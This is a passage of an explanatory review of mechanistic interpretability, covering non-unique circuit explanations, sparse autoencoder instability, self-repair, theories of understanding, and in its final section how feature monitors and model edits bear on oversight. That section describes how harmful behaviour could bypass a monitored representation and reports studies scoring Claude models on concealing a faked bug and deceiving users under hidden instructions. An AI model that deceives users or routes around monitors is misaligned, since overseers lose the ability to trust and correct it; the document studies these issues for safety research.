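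The algorithm-first strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and uses interchange interventions to find neurons that match its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, although they list 56 that are possible in a network of this depth. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. This number is harder to dismiss than 45,543 because every swap in a perfect match has the predicted effect, whereas the circuit-first search never intervened on the neurons to check the gates it assigned.

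The problem was worse in larger networks. For networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 with five. The median for the algorithm-first strategy rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

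The totals include some less serious conflicts. If one layer computes "A or B" and the next passes the value on unchanged, an explanation can place the value in either layer. Méloux and colleagues count the two placements as incompatible explanations, but it seems more natural to say the value is in both layers. A disagreement about which algorithm the network uses is harder to dismiss.

It's not clear how much of this carries over to large models. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A language model does far more tasks than these networks, but it is also far bigger, and nobody can list all its circuits. Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers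 alone.

### When the mapping does the computing

The algorithm-first strategy also depends on how researchers may translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues used rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

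- One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. This is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.
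- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, as a large network usually does.
- The network solves the task.

The network that adds a + b + c illustrates roughly why this conclusion follows. Suppose someone claims that the network first computes a + c and then adds b. No other input produces the same activations as (1, 2, 3), so a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from its activations, compute a + c = 4, and put 4 in one slot and the remaining information in others. For (4, 5, 6), it puts 10 in the first slot. If a researcher copies that 10 into the first run, the claimed algorithm predicts 10 + 2 = 12. The mapping can then translate the edited slots back into activations that make the network output 12. The claim passes the test even if the network never computes a + c, because the mapping computes it instead.

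The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find one by training. They tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. A non-linear mapping reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. An untrained network is therefore a useful control when researchers train the mapping.

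The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping, for example by requiring it to be linear. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only when the model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. That makes them look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. Using a linear mapping also means assuming that the network stores the relevant information linearly, but there is evidence that some features aren't stored that way.

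Requiring the mapping to work on new kinds of input is probably a better restriction, because it doesn't assume a particular format. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mapping did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. But the new inputs have to be different enough from the training data, because the mappings did generalise to new examples of the kind they were trained on, even in random networks.

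In practice, powerful mappings don't fit every algorithm. On a simpler task, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of mapping, apparently because even the non-linear ones were too small. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a perfect score from a very flexible mapping, but it doesn't make every high score meaningless.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

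If a network has one true set of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize similarity. An entry counted as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it.

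Only 42% of the entries were shared, and only 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B. Some of the unmatched entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they weren't all noise. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

The design of the autoencoder affects these numbers. Autoencoders with ReLU and an activity penalty were more stable, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had found that over 90% of entries were shared. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, whereas one would expect them to overlap more if they were getting closer to a complete list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries contain some entries with no counterpart in smaller ones,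 and that a further autoencoder can split entries into smaller interpretable parts. According to its results, dictionary size is a subjective choice.

More data makes dictionaries more alike, but an autoencoder can perform well long before that happens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features on Gemma-2-2B closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries converge as data increases, but only by assuming that a single best dictionary exists and that training finds it.

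These results also allow a less pessimistic reading. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur from one autoencoder to another. Similarly, two people can describe the same place on a map using different axes. One might say it is 3 km east and 4 km north, while the other uses a single axis that points straight at it and says it is 5 km along. If unstable features are like this, the subspace is a fact about the network and the individual features are partly a choice of description.

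The evidence for the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger because researchers confirmed them by intervention. The intervention is good evidence that the model uses a representation of Texas, but not that it has any particular number of Texas features, since another dictionary might divide the same information among more or fewer features.

### Removing one part at a time

Redundancy can produce rival explanations even when researchers agree on the mapping. Suppose a network outputs max(A, B), the larger of two components' values, and both values are 1. Setting either A or B to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A search for the smallest faithful circuit might return A alone or B alone, and either would pass. With ten such components, one could remove any nine without changing the output.

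One way to divide the credit is to average over the order of removal. Removing A has an effect of 0 while B is present and 1 once B is gone, so A's average effect is ½, as is B's. This convention is reasonable, but no experiment on the network could show that it is right.

A and B in this example do the same thing whether or not anyone intervenes, but in self-repair, later components change what they do after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured a layer's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer if nothing else changes. Then they replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the score actually fell.

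For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers, which should, if anything, make the fall larger. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, changes in later components restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer there that directly adds 1 point would therefore appear to add only about 0.3 in an ablation test.

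Some of this compensation occurs without backups. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs often lower the score of the top answer, and do so less when an earlier layer stops raising it. Suppose attention adds 2 points to an answer's score and a later MLP always subtracts half of what attention adds, leaving a net gain of 1. Ablating the attention layer removes its 2 points but also the MLP's subtraction of 1, so the score falls by only 1. Half the loss seems to have been repaired, although no other component can supply the answer.

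Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families and sizes. But the repair was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

They also estimate that perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the model's final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S that depends on its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If the head's direct effect was d, the score changes by

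(S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × d,

assuming that the replacement output contributes nothing to the answer. With an original score of 10, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% difference in the divisor has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution without any component taking over its job.

When a layer is deleted from one of these language models, the later layers respond to what is missing, as they would under iterative refinement. Removing a member of an ordinary ensemble doesn't change the others' predictions. So part of the robustness that seems to favour the ensemble account comes from layers depending on one another. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for the later layers' response.

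Layers also counteract one another in intact networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine similarity between neighbours averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart mostly added unrelated or similar vectors. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. A cosine of −0.2 means only 4% of the squared length of a layer's update lies along the direction it opposes, so reversing the previous layer is a small part of what most layers do.

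Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's contribution to see whether it was causing the next layer's response. The larger they made the contribution, the more the next layer opposed it. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the direction of the missing contribution. The next layer also cancelled some parts of the contribution almost entirely while strengthening others by about half.

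Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a dictionary trained on a single layer will include features that the next layer removes. Their measurements are evidence against treating neighbouring layers as independent ensemble members. The measurements fit iterative refinement better, though not the version in which the model follows a smooth path.

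### What to do with several explanations

One response is to make the tests stricter until only one explanation passes. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by sparsity, could not single one out in their networks. Rejecting an otherwise good explanation because it has one extra neuron would also be odd. They are more hopeful about a fuller form of causal abstraction, which has to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. That would reject "A alone" as an explanation of max(A, B), because B also affects the output when A is missing.

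A unique explanation may not exist. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make identical predictions. Combining several kinds of test still makes sense, because each can rule out some explanations. Wang and colleagues did this for the indirect-object circuit.

Another response is to treat some explanations as equivalent. Sun and Toneva consider two interpretations the same if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this without working out what either network does. For each network they make altered copies, changing only parts that shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own copy or to those of the other network. If its own copy is the closer match a fraction p of the time,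 averaged over both networks, the score is

1 − |2p − 1|.

A score of 1 means that the copy wins half the time, so the comparison can't distinguish the two networks. A score of 0 can mean that the copy always wins.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the scores also reflected broader similarities. On the indirect-object task, the score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

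This is a promising way to avoid arguing over trivial differences, but it is still subject to the identifiability problem. To make altered copies of a language model, Sun and Toneva use published circuits to identify which components are outside the circuit. If a circuit leaves out a redundant component, altering that component may change the mechanism they meant to preserve. They also compare activations using linear maps, so they too must assume something about how networks store information.

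People who mainly want to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. They don't need to choose between two explanations that agree about every intervention they plan to make. They would need to choose if the explanations disagreed about inputs the model might later receive, and they could then test the model on those inputs.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

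The difference between the ensemble and hierarchical-feature accounts is factual when they predict different experimental results. Researchers can change an early feature and check whether later features respond as the hierarchical account predicts. They can also measure whether the errors of different layers are independent enough to cancel, or whether a layer's contribution stays the same when an earlier layer is removed. The results may differ between parts of the same model, as Csordás and colleagues found for the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B.

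Other disagreements are about description, such as how to divide the last layer of Olson and colleagues' networks into subclassifiers. The number of steps in a circuit can also depend on the type of transcoder. In Dherin and Munn's expansion of a residual network, choosing the point to expand around determines the sizes of the averaging and composition terms. But no fact determines how small the composition terms must be for the network to count as an ensemble.

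In Doimo and colleagues' wide networks, the two kinds of disagreement can look alike. One person might call each large enough group of last-layer neurons a member of an ensemble, while another says that the layer stores one set of features many times. Both would expect the network to keep working after losing many random neurons, and every group to fail if the features that the groups share disappeared from the layer below. Their disagreement would become factual if, for example, the first person also claimed that different groups rely on different features from that layer.

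## What it takes to understand a network

People might still not understand a network even if only one explanation of it passed every test. The tests compare an explanation with the network, but understanding also depends on what a person can do with the explanation. A network can also be good at a subject without people understanding that subject any better.

### Explanations, people and networks

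Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, combines several philosophical accounts of understanding why something happened. A person needs an explanation that leaves out irrelevant information and is at least roughly correct. They must also accept it for good reasons and be able to work with it. The tests that researchers apply to circuits can show that an explanation is correct and give good reasons to accept it, but they can't give anyone the ability to work with it.

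Beisbart takes a list of the abilities necessary for understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands an explanation can put it in their own words, work out what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different, and find the right explanation for a slightly different outcome. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt about Dallas with "Austin". A person who understands why should expect "Sacramento" if researchers replace the Texas features with California ones, and should be able to guess from the answer "Sacramento" which state the model had represented. Someone could memorize the whole attribution graph without being able to do either.

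Whether the network itself understands anything is a separate question. Beisbart gives the example of 32 networks that researchers trained to forecast the weather with almost no scientific knowledge built in. Their combined forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. The networks may contain an explanation of the weather, but scientists can't use it if they don't know whether it's there.

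Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a modest definition under which a network understands something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the subject, stays reliably connected to it and supports good predictions. A network that has only memorised its training examples doesn't qualify. Freeborn suggests that current networks often meet this definition, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of fragments that each work only locally. The arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B fit this description well. By this definition, the model had some understanding of arithmetic before anyone knew how it did the calculations.

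### A complete list of weights

One way to explain a network's output on a given input is to list every weight in the network and every operation it performs on that input. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation". It is accurate, it follows the causes step by step, and one wrong number would refute it. It also amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

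But someone who checked every line of the printout for the Dallas prompt probably wouldn't notice that the model works out the state first. The printout doesn't show which of the billions of numbers matter, or which of them together represent Texas. To find out what a different prompt would do, the reader would have to repeat all the arithmetic. Beisbart cites another philosopher, Henk de Regt, who calls a theory intelligible only if people can draw conclusions from it without exact calculation.

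Ayonrinde and Jaburi also complain that the straightforward explanation makes no new predictions. That is true of the record of a single run, but the weights can be used to predict the network's output for every possible input. They measure an explanation's fruitfulness by the probability it gives to data that weren't available when someone devised it, and a full list of weights would score perfectly. Their better objection is that the explanation is far too complex.

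### Five hundred readable trees

A random forest presents a different problem. *Simplifying Random Forests* (2019) points out that each tree makes sense individually, but that hundreds or thousands of them would overwhelm anyone. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives an example that uses gradient boosting instead of a random forest. A single readable tree explained 28% of the variation in household income in a survey, while 500 trees with up to six tests in a row explained 55%. Each of those 500 trees can have 64 routes, so the ensemble can contain 32,000 rules, and a single prediction uses 500 of them.

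Even a small forest can be hard to understand. Suppose a bank decides on loans by a majority vote of three tiny trees. One votes to refuse if the applicant has missed a payment, another if her income is low, and the third if she has just changed jobs. If an applicant has all three problems, anyone can see the reason for each vote. But solving any one problem wouldn't help her, because two trees would still vote to refuse. The forest's rule is to refuse anyone with at least two problems, and none of the trees contains that rule.

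Following the trees therefore doesn't show which of the applicant's circumstances were enough to settle the decision, or what she would have to change. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that both can be very hard to work out. They call a set of facts a sufficient reason if fixing those facts guarantees the answer, whatever the rest of the input. A computer can quickly check whether a set of facts is a sufficient reason for a single tree's answer, but no efficient general method is known for a forest, and most theorists believe that none exists. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision is similarly hard.

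The problem remains hard when the trees are small, but not when there are only a few of them. With linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, it can be hard with only two. So even if the ensemble account is right and a network is a large committee of simple subnetworks, it could still be hard to say why the network gave a particular answer.

### Understanding how the network came about

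Researchers disagree about what kind of understanding to seek. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that human understanding is limited, at least for now, to the architecture, objective and learning rule that produced the network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and engineers understand those lines. But what the network has learned is stored in millions of weights.

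Their argument assumes that meaningful understanding requires a compact description. They add that a system that copes with a complicated world probably can't have one, because much of what it has learned is unrelated facts. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for judging positions in Go, and any short set would leave out a lot that could improve a player's game. Similarly, researchers can't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions aren't readable.

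This position has a weakness, which is that the same recipe produces many different networks. Allen-Zhu and Li's ten CIFAR-100 networks had the same architecture, objective and learning rule, yet they made different mistakes. Knowing the recipe doesn't help predict which network will misclassify a given photograph. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) finds that even if someone also knew every connection and every training example, it would still be an open question what it means to understand the network.

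A network's methods can be understandable even if it stores many unrelated facts. An encyclopaedia is hard to compress, but one sentence can explain how to look something up in it. Similarly, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas doesn't follow from any simpler principle, but the two steps the model takes to reach it can be described briefly.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and they expect compact descriptions in simple domains. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a possible example, a network that judges depth from pairs of images, as people do with two eyes. Researchers traced its weights and found that it mainly suppresses false matches between the two images, rather than looking for true ones. This is an insight into how a trained network works, but the task is narrow.

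### Parts and their organisation

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend the mechanist position that researchers should look for parts and activities organised so that they produce the behaviour. In the Dallas example, the parts are groups of features, which act by switching on other features and raising the scores of words. They are organised so that the network gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas. The printout of weights also includes parts and activities, but at a level of detail that hides this organisation. In the forest, the missing organisation is the vote among the trees.

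Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can describe a nerve cell's firing as a single event or as the result of channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and neither is more real than the other. For neural networks, they recommend choosing the division that best supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

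An explanation can still fail, because intervening on the chosen parts may not have the predicted effect. But more than one way of dividing the network into parts may pass this test, and then the mechanist position provides no way to tell which explanation is better.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network has an ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. They count other explanations as faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. But by that definition a printout of the network's weights and operations is perfectly faithful, so something besides faithfulness must distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

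### Which explanation is better?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose ranking explanations by "virtues", qualities they take to be signs of truth. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important.

A fruitful explanation is right about things it wasn't designed to explain. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit is somewhat fruitful, because it predicted that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes when a text repeats both names.

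An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. The printout of weights does badly here. Suppose that rounding one weight shortens the printout by 10 bits and lowers the first term by 0.1 (using logarithms to base 2, so that both terms are in bits). The total rises by 9.9, so the discarded digits were doing almost no explanatory work. By contrast, changing "Texas" to "Florida" in the explanation of the Dallas prompt would ruin its predictions without making it any simpler.

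Simplicity is harder to define, and different measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with 10 entries from a dictionary of 1,024, and another uses 8 entries from a dictionary of 1,048,576. The second description is simpler by number of entries. But identifying an entry takes 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one, so the first description is shorter, at about 100 bits rather than 160 (ignoring the strength of each entry). Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length for sparse autoencoders, partly because it discourages splitting features unnecessarily. They acknowledge that how to measure the simplicity of explanations in general is an open question.

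Simplicity is also a doubtful sign of truth here. Training rewards a network for good outputs, and nothing in training ensures that the network's mechanism will be easy to describe. Preferring simple explanations can also leave out redundant parts of the mechanism, as searching for the smallest faithful circuit can.

### Usefulness as the test

Pragmatists, including Nanda and colleagues (2025), ask whether an interpretability method helps with a concrete task, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and whether it does so better than simpler alternatives.

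Such comparisons can expose weaknesses that are not apparent from an impressive list of features. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Google DeepMind found its research on sparse autoencoders disappointing and made it a lower priority.

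For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, practical usefulness is one kind of fruitfulness. It isn't a substitute for understanding, because a tool can work for reasons that nobody knows. For example, a detector of harmful intent might actually respond to aggressive wording. It would do well on a test where the harmful requests were also the aggressive ones, but miss a polite request for something dangerous. Someone who knew how the detector worked could anticipate this. A purely pragmatic test would also reject a correct explanation if it didn't help with any task researchers had tried so far.

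### Are large models too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the search for mechanisms will succeed. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while people can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is roughly a kilobyte, or a billionth of a terabyte. They argue that if an explanation that short could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably be much smaller too. They also think that compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise.

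The argument about size is good evidence that an entire model can't be explained in one paragraph, but a single behaviour still might be, because the model may need the rest of its weights for everything else it does.

A more serious problem is that an explanation that holds for most prompts may fail on the few where people most need it. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was evidently incomplete.

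They recommend studying higher-level patterns of activity across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. In support, they point out that models often behave much the same after losing whole layers. But McGrath and colleagues found, by measuring what individual layers do, that later components partly compensate for an ablated layer. Robustness to deletion therefore doesn't show that the parts are uninformative. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels. If they are right, looking for causes in patterns across many neurons is a form of mechanistic explanation rather than an alternative to it.

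### Trained networks and arbitrary circuits

Another sceptical argument is based on computational complexity. In computer science terms, a neural network is a kind of circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations, and there is strong evidence that no efficient method can explain every circuit. *Hard to Explain* (2024) uses the fact that a computer can efficiently turn any logical formula into an equivalent network.

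Suppose a formula has 100 yes-or-no variables, and nobody knows whether any combination of values makes it true. The formula is converted into a network, which outputs "false" on one input. Checking every combination would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. A method that could always tell whether the output is "false" for every other input would also determine whether any given formula can be true, which is a standard example of a problem that theorists believe has no efficient solution. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, explanations stay in the same class of difficulty if they only have to cover realistic inputs.

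The natural reply is that trained networks aren't arbitrary circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network does well on new data only to the extent that it has learned regularities in the world, and that regularities make a system compressible. Nobody deliberately builds a hard formula into a network when training it, so the worst cases may hardly ever occur in practice.

Random forests provide some support for this. Bassan and colleagues' theorems cover the worst possible forests, but *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) cites work in which automated logic solvers analysed large tree ensembles efficiently. Worst-case theorems are evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse the forests people use in practice. Even so, a solver's list of the facts that settled a loan application doesn't explain how the combined votes of 500 trees made those facts decisive.

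The reply also can't show that trained networks are understandable, since a short description may not help anyone understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed file contains the same information as the original in less space but is no easier to understand. A network's regularities might also involve what they call "alien concepts", which people couldn't grasp even with good explanations. The weak form of their "Explanatory Optimism" is the assumption that most of what matters in a network is understandable, and they say they offer no argument for it.

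The curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the Texas features show that people can understand some of what trained networks do. But these examples are a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to publish a circuit they understand.

### What each account could explain

The ensemble account could mainly explain why a network is accurate and robust. Someone who understands the variance formula can predict the effect of adding members, but not the effect of changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in a prompt.

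This kind of understanding resembles the physics of gases. Lillicrap and Kording note that temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. The random groups of neurons in Doimo and colleagues' wide networks are interchangeable in much the same way as atoms, so statistics describes them well. Statistics would describe a layer much less well if only one direction in it could represent Texas.

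The hierarchical-feature account is meant to explain how a network reached a particular answer. If it is right about the Dallas prompt, people can predict the effect of swapping the state and trace a wrong answer to the step that went wrong. But each explanation covers very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise circuit research for studying circuits one at a time and rarely finding general laws, which the variance formula provides.

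Iterative refinement could explain why a network still gives a reasonable answer without its last few layers, and which answers would change. The heuristics account could explain why a model fails on one sum but gets a similar one right, provided that researchers can identify the rules before they see the mistakes.

Understanding even a single layer may take more than one of these explanations. Suppose a wide network mistakes a wolf for a dog because an early layer misclassified the snout, and the last layer holds many copies of the resulting "dog" feature. The ensemble account would explain why removing 400 of the 512 neurons in the last layer doesn't change the answer. Explaining the mistake would require tracing the "dog" feature back to the misclassified snout.

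## What each account implies for trust and oversight

People who oversee a model want to notice when it misbehaves, correct it, and know whether it will behave as well in use as it did in testing. How they do this depends on what they assume about how it computes. The accounts in the earlier sections bear on four practical questions: whether to monitor a model's internal features, whether editing one part can remove a behaviour, whether to rely on the model's written reasoning, and how far to trust it on unfamiliar inputs.

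### Monitoring a few features

The case for monitoring features comes from the hierarchical-feature account. If a model can do something harmful only by first computing certain intermediate features, a monitor that reads those features should catch it. But the monitor fails if the model can produce the same behaviour by another route. For example, a monitor on the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would miss whatever the model computed through its direct link from Dallas to Austin.

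Redundancy can help or hurt a monitor. If ten groups of neurons each hold a copy of the same feature whenever it is present, reading any one group is enough, and reading several reduces the noise. But if the model can produce a behaviour by ten separate routes, and uses them one at a time and equally often, a monitor on one route catches only a tenth of the cases. The last layer of Doimo and colleagues' wide networks is like the first case. Self-repair is closer to the second, because later components can take over when an earlier one fails.

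Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give some of the best evidence that a small set of readable representations carries much of a model's reasoning. They studied Anthropic's Claude models with a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

which is the average rate at which the final residual stream changes when the stream at layer ℓ changes. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later positions in the text. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token. The top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context.

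Each token has its own direction in activation space at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. When a model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 two-step questions, such replacements produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

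They also checked whether anything outside the J-space carried the same information. Without using the lens, they built a probe for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept, then split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. A monitor needs this kind of bottleneck. The result also supports the usual caution about probes, since most of the probe's variance lay in the remainder, which had little direct effect on the answer.

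The main objection is that some behaviour doesn't go through the bottleneck. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text, so it must also have represented the language in some other way. Similarly, it could break lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens, although numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was.

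Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Their lens has only one direction per token, so it may miss a plan whose key concept has no single-token name. Such a monitor is probably better at catching a plan the model works out on the spot than a habit it learned in training.

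### Editing one part of a model

The ensemble account suggests that editing one place where a model stores a fact might not correct it, because other parts of the network may hold copies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it.

To find facts, they used causal tracing, the same kind of activation patching as in Liu and colleagues' Space Needle experiment. After adding noise to the subject of a prompt, they restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers. If p is the probability of the right answer, the tracing effect is

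(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised).

In their example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. They then used ROME, an editing method, to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

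They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using three other editing methods, and the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

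Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, which means an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. But overriding a fact doesn't show that the edited layer held a copy of it. Suppose the middle layers add 5 points to the score of "Spain", and an edit to an earlier layer adds 9 points to the score of "Sweden". The model now answers "Sweden", but the 5 points for "Spain" may still be there. If a differently worded prompt reduced the edit's contribution to 4 points, the original answer would return. That may not matter much for correcting an outdated fact, but it does for removing knowledge of how to build a weapon.

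The results also suggest that editing can work despite redundancy. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. So a single edit can easily change an answer, even in a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact. But these were small models completing short factual prompts, and a tendency to deceive might be much harder to override than the location of a university.

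Gurnee and colleagues have since tried a similar test on honesty. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it during a task, which made it more honest even when nobody interrupted it. In one benchmark, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting it as real. Ablating the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. Those directions evidently accounted for most of the improvement.

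In a second benchmark, the model played roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's to 0.48. The gap between the two models therefore shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement didn't depend on those directions. Behaviours seem to differ in whether they have a small set of features to edit, so researchers can't assume that one exists.

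### When reasoning has to pass through text

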